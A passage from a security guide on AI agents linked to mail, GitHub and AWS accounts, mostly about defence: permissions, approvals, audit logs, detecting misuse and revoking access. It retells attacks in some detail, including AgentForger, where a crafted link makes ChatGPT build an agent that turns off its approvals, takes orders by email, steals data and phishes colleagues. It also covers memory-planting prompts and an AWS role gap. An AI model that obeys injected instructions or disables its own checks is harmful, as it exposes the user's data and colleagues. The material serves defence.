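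Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Goodin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* that ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat. That closes this route for sending data out. Goodin doesn't mention any change to how a shared file can write to memory, and OpenAI cautions that its link check doesn't guarantee that a page is free of harmful instructions. Blocking the links also wouldn't delete a false rule that ChatGPT had already saved, so anyone who shared a suspicious file should check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

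### A link that built an agent

In 2026, Zenity Labs found that one click could create a complete agent in an employee's ChatGPT account. The flaw was in the builder for workspace agents, whose web address could contain an opening prompt that ChatGPT submitted as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a link to the genuine chatgpt.com site and email it to an employee.

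The researchers called the attack AgentForger. In their demonstration, the builder did the following after the click:

1. It created an agent called "TASK Mail Operator" from a standard template.
2. It attached services that the employee had already connected, so no new consent screen appeared.
3. It changed Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
4. It published the agent and gave it twelve hourly schedules, five minutes apart.
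5. It started a preview, which acted on the employee's real accounts.

The agent then ran 288 times a day. Each time, it checked the employee's Outlook mailbox for messages from the attacker with a subject beginning "TASK", followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results. The attacker could give it new work at any time by sending another email.

In a second article, Zenity Labs reported that the agent, following these orders, listed the company's people and projects, found a file with employees' pay, and searched Slack for passwords. It also sent colleagues a Teams message, in the employee's name, with a link to a fake login page. The tests used prepared data, but they illustrate why connecting several services to one agent is risky. An attacker who controlled the agent could use a project name from Slack to find the right file in SharePoint.

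The employee had to be signed in to ChatGPT, with access to workspace agents and at least one connected service. That excluded some companies, because workspace agents were off by default for Enterprise customers at launch, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the address that carried the prompt, and Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) made the finding public on 23 July.

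A second cause, according to Zenity Labs, is that the same prompt could both create the agent and turn off its approvals. Neither its articles nor The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports a change to that. If it remains possible, an attacker who finds another way to submit a prompt to the builder could turn off the approvals again. An employee who discovered such an agent would also have to delete it. Disconnecting Outlook would stop it from receiving orders, but the agent and its schedules would presumably remain, with access to any other services attached to it.

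### Whether this has happened outside research

The published accounts of these two attacks, and of the Drift, Context AI and Klue breaches, contain no confirmed case of a company's connected agent leaving behind a change that kept access open. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says there is no evidence that anyone abused the builder before the fix. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that thefts had already occurred, but it does so in a summary labelled as AI-generated. Radware, which discovered the attack, reports no victims, so the thefts described in the summary may have been the demonstrations.

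Intruders make lasting changes when they have the access. In Salesloft's GitHub account, for example, they added a guest user and set up workflows. But they had entered the account themselves and didn't have to trick an agent into making the changes.

Companies have also tried to plant lasting instructions in AI assistants to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies had put them behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened an assistant with a prompt to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. Website owners can install ready-made software that adds such buttons.

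These were real attempts by ordinary businesses, but the aim was advertising. Microsoft doesn't say how many succeeded, though it found that results varied between assistants and that some earlier attempts no longer worked. The method closely resembles AgentForger, since both put a prompt in a link to a genuine AI site. Staff should be as cautious with a link that opens an assistant with text already filled in as with an attachment from a stranger.

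### Withholding the permissions

An agent can't leave a deploy key behind if its token can't create one. For most jobs, the company can refuse the permissions in the table. On GitHub, these are Administration, Webhooks and Workflows, and for Gmail, they are the two settings scopes. Drive's scopes can't separate editing from sharing, so a Workspace administrator should turn off sharing outside the company for the agent's account. Microsoft 365 blocks automatic forwarding to outside addresses by default, and administrators should keep that setting.

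On AWS, refusing every action that manages users and roles still leaves a gap. Each function runs with its own role. To create a function with a powerful role, an agent needs `iam:PassRole`, the permission to assign a role to an AWS service. It doesn't need that permission to change the code of an existing function, which already has a role. If that role can create access keys, the agent's new code can create them too. A company that wants an agent to maintain functions should specify which ones the agent may change and check what their roles allow.

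An administrator can set separate permissions at the provider for running agents, building them, publishing them, and publishing them with agent-owned connections. Most employees probably only need to run agents. The last permission deserves the most caution because anyone who can use such an agent may be able to read data or act with its creator's access. OpenAI recommends using a service account for these connections.

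ChatGPT also lets another system start a workspace agent with an access token. Administrators should record this token like any other credential. It can't currently be used to retrieve the agent's answer, but someone who steals it could still start an agent that emails its results elsewhere.

### Approval that the agent can't turn off

Some jobs involve changing access, such as setting up accounts for new employees. A person should approve each change in a place the agent can't alter. In the AgentForger demonstration, ChatGPT had an approval setting for sending mail, but the attacker's prompt turned it off. The approver should see the exact change, such as "give this outside address permission to edit this folder", not just a request to update sharing.

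In ChatGPT, the person who builds an agent can restrict its actions, for example by allowing email only to one domain, and administrators can set such limits for the whole workspace. The workspace limits protect better against a forged agent, because the prompt that builds the agent runs with the employee's permissions, not the administrator's. A rule that allowed email only within the company would have stopped the agent from mailing its results to the attacker, but not from sending colleagues the fake login page in Teams.

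These rules restrict the requests an agent can make to a service, but not the data the service returns. OpenAI gives the example of a rule against searching for the word "confidential". A permitted search could still return an email that contains the word.

On GitHub, a company can require a person to review every change to a repository's default branch, which normally holds the official version of the code. This stops an agent from adding a nightly workflow unnoticed, because GitHub runs scheduled workflows only from that branch. But a workflow that starts whenever somebody uploads code can run from any branch, before anyone has reviewed it, so the company also needs to withhold the Workflows permission from the agent.

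### Temporary identities

An agent can also do each task under an identity that expires when the task ends. This ends the agent's own access, but anything it creates can remain. For example, an agent with a one-hour GitHub App token that includes the Administration permission can create a deploy key that never expires.

Temporary identities are more useful for finding out which run made a change. If the engineer's company names each AWS session after the job and date, such as `build-report-2026-12-04`, CloudTrail shows that name beside everything the session did. With a shared access key, an investigator would see only that somebody used the key.

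If an agent has to create users, functions or schedules, it can do so in a separate AWS account that contains nothing else. After a review, the company copies the result to its main account and clears out the separate one. This takes extra time, but a forgotten function there can't reach customer data unless somebody has connected the two accounts.

### Comparing settings before and after a task

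Even with these limits, somebody may grant a permission by mistake, so the company should check whether a task has changed who or what has access. The check has four steps:

1. Before the task, a script saves the current settings: deploy keys, webhooks, workflow files and collaborators on GitHub; filters, forwarding addresses and delegates in the mailbox; and users, keys, trust policies, functions and schedules in AWS.
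2. The agent does its work.
3. The script saves the same settings again and lists every difference.
4. A person matches each difference to the task and reverses any that the task doesn't explain.

The script should have its own credential, which can read settings but not change them, and should save its results where the agent can't edit them. It needs some permissions that the agent should not have, such as read access to a repository's administration settings to list deploy keys.

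Suppose the engineer had kept the broad GitHub grant and a fake build notice had persuaded the agent to add a deploy key. The second list might contain this new entry:

```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "title": "build-cache",
  "created_at": "2026-12-04T06:02:11Z",
  "read_only": false,
  "added_by": "engineer",
  "last_used": null
}
```

The deploy key's title looks harmless, and the entry names the engineer because the agent was using the engineer's account. But the key can write to the repository, and it appeared two minutes into the six o'clock run, which was only supposed to read. The script should compare whole entries, not just count them, since an attacker could delete one key and add another. GitHub doesn't allow anyone to edit a deploy key, so a replacement always appears as a new entry.

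On AWS, such a script should request the current users and keys directly rather than use the credential report. The report lists users and their keys, but it can be up to four hours old when AWS returns it. Two reports requested half an hour apart may be identical even if the agent created a key in between.

A comparison also can't detect a change that the agent made and reversed during the task. If an agent published a file, waited for somebody to download it and then removed the link, the two lists would match, and only the service's log would record what happened. Other changes come later, for example when a workflow file added on Monday creates a key on Thursday. The company should therefore also compare the settings with an approved list every week, whether or not an agent has been working.

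### The build report

With the narrow grants recommended earlier, the engineer's agent can't make any of the changes listed for GitHub, Gmail or AWS. A weekly comparison should be enough to show whether somebody has widened the grants or added a key, and comparing before and after every run would be excessive.

The provider's side needs its own check. The approved list there is short:

- one agent, visible only to the engineer
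- one schedule, at six in the morning
- three connections, with only read actions turned on
- no saved memories
- no access tokens that let another system start the agent.

The engineer can check this in a few minutes. A second schedule or an unfamiliar agent would be a reason to investigate at once.

The job becomes riskier if the team later asks the agent to fix failed builds as well as report them, because it then needs permission to write code and propose changes. If the company withholds the Workflows permission, GitHub will reject any change the agent makes to the workflow files. But an existing workflow may run a script such as `build.sh`, which the agent can now edit. If that workflow has an AWS key with broad permissions, an altered script could use the key to create a new AWS user as soon as the agent uploads its branch.

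Before the agent gets write access, the company should make its AWS credentials available only to workflows on the main branch and require a person to review each change before it reaches that branch. The reviewer should read changes to build scripts as carefully as changes to permissions. The company should also compare its AWS settings before and after the first build that uses the agent's code.

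## Detecting misuse and ending access

Comparing settings can reveal a new deploy key or forwarding rule, but a thief who only reads the engineer's mail changes no settings. The services and the agent's provider keep logs that contain evidence of this reading, but whether a company can see these logs often depends on its subscription.

### Which logs exist and how long they last

| Record | What it shows about a connector | Who can get it | How long it lasts |
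| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's OAuth log | Grants and revocations; on some editions also each request, with its method, network address and the size of the response | Any Workspace administrator with the right privileges; requests only on certain editions, such as Enterprise Standard and Plus | Six months |
| Google's Gmail log | Activity on individual messages | Administrators with access to Google's audit tool | Six months |
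| GitHub's audit log | Changes to settings and access, API requests, and Git events such as cloning a repository | Free and Team plans omit API requests and Git events | 180 days for enterprises, but seven days for Git events |
| AWS CloudTrail | Changes to users, keys, roles and functions; reads of stored files only if the company has turned that on | Every account | 90 days, or longer if the company stores the log |
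| Anthropic's audit log for Claude | Sign-ins, files and chats, without their content | Enterprise | 180 days |
| Anthropic's Compliance API for Claude | Prompts, responses and connector calls | Enterprise, for Cowork and Claude Code sessions | Six years for activity events; otherwise it depends on the type of session and the company's settings |
| OpenAI's compliance logs for ChatGPT | For many apps, the requests and responses, plus connections and disconnections | Enterprise and Edu | 30 days |

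The short limits matter because companies often discover thefts late. The intruders at Salesloft were in its GitHub account about five months before the data thefts. If a thief clones all 120 repositories, GitHub's record of the cloning disappears after a week. A company should therefore copy its logs to its own storage. OpenAI advises customers who need to keep its logs for more than 30 days to download them continuously.

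Some records exist only if someone turns them on beforehand, and Anthropic warns that enabling the Compliance API late leaves permanent gaps. The Compliance API is the most useful source of Claude records on connectors because its session records include calls to MCP tools, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, though this coverage is still in beta. Anthropic lists no connector events for the ordinary audit log. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* tells companies to confirm what ChatGPT's logs cover for each app before relying on them.

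A ten-person company on GitHub Team and ChatGPT Business gets very little of this. If a token is stolen, the company should assume that the thief read everything the token could access.

Logs are also less useful if the agent works under an employee's name. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that every downstream log then attributes the agent's actions to the employee. The dedicated accounts that Anthropic recommends for Claude Tag avoid this problem. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

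### Signs of misuse

An agent with one narrow job is easy to monitor because its normal behaviour is so regular. The engineer's agent runs once a day from its provider's network addresses and reads about 20 messages, two repositories and one folder of logs. The company could set alerts for:

- any request outside the hours of 5:55 to 6:30
- a network address that doesn't belong to the provider
- a new client name, which is the label a program uses to identify itself to a service
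- more than 100 messages in one run
- a bulk export, or the deletion of one
- any request that the service refused.

Similar alerts would have caught much of the Drift activity. Larsen and colleagues list unusual client names, such as `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0`, and IP addresses at cloud hosting companies and on Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The attackers later deleted their query jobs, but the log entries remained.

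*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes the incident at two customers of the security company Darktrace. On 17 August 2025, an account at the first customer logged in through Drift from an unusual IP address while its user was active somewhere else. The account made many Salesforce requests, started what was probably a bulk export, and then sent a deletion request. At the second customer the next day, the whole sequence finished within a minute of the login. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the user, but the customer had configured it to wait for a person's confirmation.

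Nobody can investigate and respond to an alert within a minute. For a scheduled job, the company could therefore suspend the agent's access automatically after an alert, since a false alarm would mean only one missed report. Suspending an employee's own account needs more caution because a false alarm would lock that person out of their work.

After the Klue breach, FINRA told firms to look for large volumes of automated queries over short periods, and for token use that departs from normal business. It also published the attackers' network addresses, which are useful for searching old logs, but an attacker can easily switch to different ones.

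Alerts also depend on how quickly events appear in a log. Google says events can take up to a few hours to appear in the OAuth log but usually reach the Gmail log within a couple of minutes. According to Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025), since September 2025 more administrators can search the Gmail log, and a company's own software can retrieve it automatically.

### Telling a stolen token from a misled agent

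A thief with a copied token works without the agent, while a misled agent makes the harmful requests itself. The two leave different traces.

| | A thief uses a stolen token | The agent follows a stranger's instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network address and client name | Usually new | The usual ones |
| Time | Any | During one of the agent's runs |
| What is unusual at the service | The source, speed or volume of the requests | The file, search or recipient |
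| The agent provider's log | No matching run | A run containing the same requests, and perhaps the text that caused them |

The best test is to match each request in the service's log with the provider's record of the agent's actions. A request without a match suggests a stolen token. If there is a match, the agent made the request, and the transcript may contain the email that misled it.

Tracing misuse to its source requires logs from both the affected service and the agent's provider. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the service can see the harmful actions but not the account behind them, while the provider knows the account but has no efficient way to find the right session from an outsider's report. When an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped it without knowing whose it was. OpenAI had separately noticed odd behaviour in one of its own evaluations,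 and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

On GitHub, an enterprise can search its audit log for everything done with a particular token. The log stores a hash of the token, a fingerprint calculated from it. An investigator calculates the same hash and searches for it, as GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* describes. If a thief and the agent have both used the token, the results will probably show two sets of IP addresses.

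Either kind of misuse can look like normal activity. An intruder using the token holder's own servers has the expected address and can copy the client name. A misled agent has a valid token, the right address and a reason to be running, so a request for one more file looks like part of its job. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that even a complete record linking each action to an agent and a task can't establish whether the user intended the action. The team can respond before settling this question because the first steps are the same either way.

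### Ending access, in order

1. Pause the agent's schedule and stop any run in progress. A misled agent may still be working, and once it has stopped, any new requests must come from somewhere else. If this takes more than a minute, go straight to the next step.
2. Revoke the grant or disable the key at the service, because only the service can refuse a token that somebody has copied. For an AWS role, an administrator can refuse all credentials issued before a chosen time.
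3. Block the app from reconnecting. Otherwise the engineer may see a broken connection and repair it, which would give a new token to a holder that an attacker still controls.
4. End the engineer's login sessions and change the password, using a clean computer. A thief with a working login could approve a new grant, and malware on the old laptop could steal the new password too.
5. Copy the logs that expire soonest. The team needs them to work out what the thief took, but they can wait until the access has ended.
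6. Disconnect the service in the agent's settings, which removes the provider's stored connection. Doing this earlier could take the connection off a list that the investigators still need.
7. Remove lasting changes, since a forwarding rule or a new key works without the original token.
8. Replace every secret that the thief could have read, starting with those for production systems. If enough people are available, some of them should begin this as soon as step 2 is complete.
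9. Delete the agent account or project last, if nobody needs it, because deleting it can remove the history that shows what was exposed.

This procedure is less reliable if the agent has passed narrower tokens on to other agents. South calls revoking access along such a chain a largely unsolved problem, because cutting off the first agent may not invalidate the tokens it handed out. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets companies notify one another of security events, could communicate the revocation quickly if every party supports it. South also suggests credentials that permit only a fixed number of operations, which would limit the damage if access is revoked late.

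### What each action ends

| Action | What it ends | What it can leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing out of the agent | The login on that browser or device | The connection, scheduled tasks and all tokens |
| Pressing "Disconnect" in the agent's settings | The agent's use of that connected account | Valid tokens at the service, other connected accounts, chats, files and memories |
| Revoking the grant at the service | The refresh token and, at some services, access tokens at once | Access tokens that the service doesn't recheck, other grants and keys, and copied data |
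| Resetting the password | At Google, tokens that can read mail; at Microsoft, tokens obtained with the password | Google tokens for the calendar alone, GitHub tokens and AWS keys |
| Disabling the user in the company login system | New sign-ins and new tokens through that system | Access tokens until they expire, some applications' own sessions, and keys that don't depend on that system |
| Deleting the agent account | Use of the agent through that account | The grant at the service, copied tokens and leaked secrets |

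**Signing out.** Scheduled tasks continue after the user signs out. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* also describes tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, and signing out presumably doesn't stop those either.

**Disconnecting.** According to Anthropic, pressing "Disconnect" removes Claude's access immediately, but this may not stop a thief who has a copy of the token. Anthropic's instructions for its Google connectors treat "Delete all connections", on the Google account's own page, as a separate action. After a user disconnects one account in ChatGPT, other accounts can remain active, as can connections managed by an administrator, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. The French company Mistral AI says that when a user disconnects a connector that has indexed their files in advance, the index remains. Restricting an app does less than disconnecting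 it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that changing a permission neither disconnects the app nor revokes its access at the service.

**Revoking the grant.** When a user revokes an app's authorisation on GitHub, GitHub revokes all the tokens that belong to it. Microsoft 365 is slower, as explained earlier. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, also says an intruder keeps access until the access token expires. An administrator should also check how many people a revocation will affect. Nylas' *Fix OAuth invalid_grant token errors*, a guide from a company that connects applications to mailboxes, warns that removing an app's access for a whole organisation ends every user's grant at once. This is appropriate if the token holder has been breached, but excessive if only one laptop was infected.

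**Resetting the password.** Resetting a Google password automatically cancels mail tokens, except those for programs built on Google's Apps Script platform. App passwords, which older mail programs use, also keep working, and a mail session that is already open can last until its access token expires. Tokens that cover only the calendar also survive, according to Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with calendar scopes aren't turning invalid*. GitHub's list of the reasons a token stops working doesn't include a password change.

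**Disabling the user.** Microsoft tells Entra administrators to disable the account, revoke its refresh tokens and disable the user's devices. Even then, Entra can't directly end a session that another application controls. If the company has set up automatic provisioning, Entra typically updates other applications' accounts every 20 to 40 minutes. In GitHub Enterprise Cloud, an enterprise owner can separately revoke a person's single sign-on authorisations.

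**Deleting the agent account.** OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise in their instructions for disconnecting services that deleting an account revokes its grants. A company that is deleting an account should revoke the grants first, while it can still see which services the account is connected to.

### Confirming that access has ended

If the company holds the old tokens, it can test whether they still work. It should test the access token and the refresh token separately, because one can fail while the other still works. Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* tells developers how to recognise a revoked token by the error it produces. WorkOS, which sells login software, explains that a failed refresh normally returns `invalid_grant`, but returns `admin_policy_enforced` if an administrator has restricted the service. The second code therefore shows that the administrator's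 block is working.

An expired token will also fail, so the test is convincing only if the same token worked shortly before it was revoked. A company can practise this with a harmless test app.

When the agent's provider holds the tokens, the company can't test directly whether they still work. It can ask the agent to read a harmless message, and if access has ended, the agent should ask to reconnect. This tests only the provider's connection, so the company also has to check the service's log to see whether anyone else still has access. On GitHub, an `oauth_authorization.destroy` event may also appear in the user's security log when a token stops being valid.

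Google's log entries can be delayed by up to a few hours, so an empty log immediately after revocation proves very little, and somebody should check again the next morning. Google also warns that in rare cases an event may never appear.

The team should then compare each service's settings with its approved list, and repeat the comparison a few weeks later, because attackers can create accounts that don't depend on the revoked tokens. Foulger reports that the attackers in the Drift case created at least one new user account in early September 2025, roughly two weeks after Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked the tokens.

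### Replacing exposed secrets

A thief who has read a database password can keep using it after the company revokes the token. After its breach, Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts was not enough, and told them to replace the secrets before deleting anything. The database will still accept a leaked password after the project that stored it is deleted, and the customer may then have trouble working out which other secrets the project contained.

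The team should search everything the token could read, unless a reliable log shows exactly what the thief opened. For the Drift thefts, Larsen and colleagues suggested searching Salesforce for:

- `AKIA`, which appears at the start of the identifiers of long-term AWS keys
- `snowflakecomputing.com`
- `password`, `secret` and `key`
- the addresses of the company's login pages.

They also recommended TruffleHog, a free program that finds secrets in text. According to Foulger, the attackers also used it, so a company that runs it will probably find much of what the attackers found.

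For each secret, the company creates a replacement, installs it wherever the old one was used, disables the old one and confirms that it no longer works. The company should then check whether anyone used the old secret after the theft. If a thief used a leaked AWS key, for instance, the company has a second incident in AWS and should repeat the procedure there.

### A drill with the engineer's mailbox

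In this drill, a thief steals the engineer's Gmail refresh token from the token holder at 09:00, along with whatever is needed to use it. At 15:00, an administrator notices requests in the log from an unfamiliar hosting company, and at 15:20 revokes the grant.

In this drill, we assume the thief reads about 4,000 messages an hour. Under the narrow settings, the separate mailbox has received 20 build notices a day for 90 days, so it contains 1,800 messages.

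| Time | Broad: `gmail.modify` on the work account | Narrow: `gmail.readonly` on the separate account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | The thief can read 40,000 messages, send mail as the engineer and move messages to the trash | The thief can read 1,800 build notices |
| 09:27 | The thief has about 1,800 messages, perhaps beginning with those that contain "password" | The thief has every notice |
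| 15:00 | The thief has about 24,000 messages and may have used password-reset links to enter other accounts | The thief can take only new notices |
| 15:20 | The thief has about 25,300 messages, and the administrator revokes the grant | The administrator revokes the grant |
| 16:00 | The team allows for a last access token that might work until 16:20 | The team makes the same allowance |

With broad settings, faster detection would have cut the number of stolen messages by nearly half. An alert for any request outside the morning run might have gone off at noon, even with a three-hour delay in the log. If the administrator had revoked the grant at 12:20, the thief would have taken about 13,300 messages instead of 25,300.

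With narrow settings, the same alert would have come far too late, because the thief had copied everything within half an hour. Deleting notices from the separate mailbox after a week would have helped more, because the thief would have found 140 messages instead of 1,800.

At 16:00, the team with broad settings still has to:

- test the old token again after 16:20, if it has a copy, and check the OAuth log in the evening for late entries
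- look through the sent mail and the trash for anything the thief did since 09:00, and warn anyone who received a false message
- find the accounts that send password resets to this address, and recover any that the thief entered
- search all 40,000 messages for secrets and replace them, which could take days
- tell whoever is responsible for customer data and contracts, since legal deadlines for notifying people may already have started
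- find out how the thief got the token, and leave the mailbox disconnected until then, even though the next morning's report will be missing.

The team with narrow settings can skip checking the sent mail, the trash and the password resets, because its token could only read mail and the mailbox is not a recovery address for any account. It still has to test the token, check the log, find the cause and search 1,800 notices for secrets. If it finds a database password in one of them, replacing that password comes first.

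The thief might also have copied the GitHub and AWS credentials. Under the broad settings, the GitHub OAuth token and the engineer's AWS key have no expiry date, and revoking the Gmail grant at 15:20 would leave both valid. Under the narrow settings, the GitHub token issued for the six o'clock run would have expired at about 07:00 and the AWS session by about 06:30, well before the theft.
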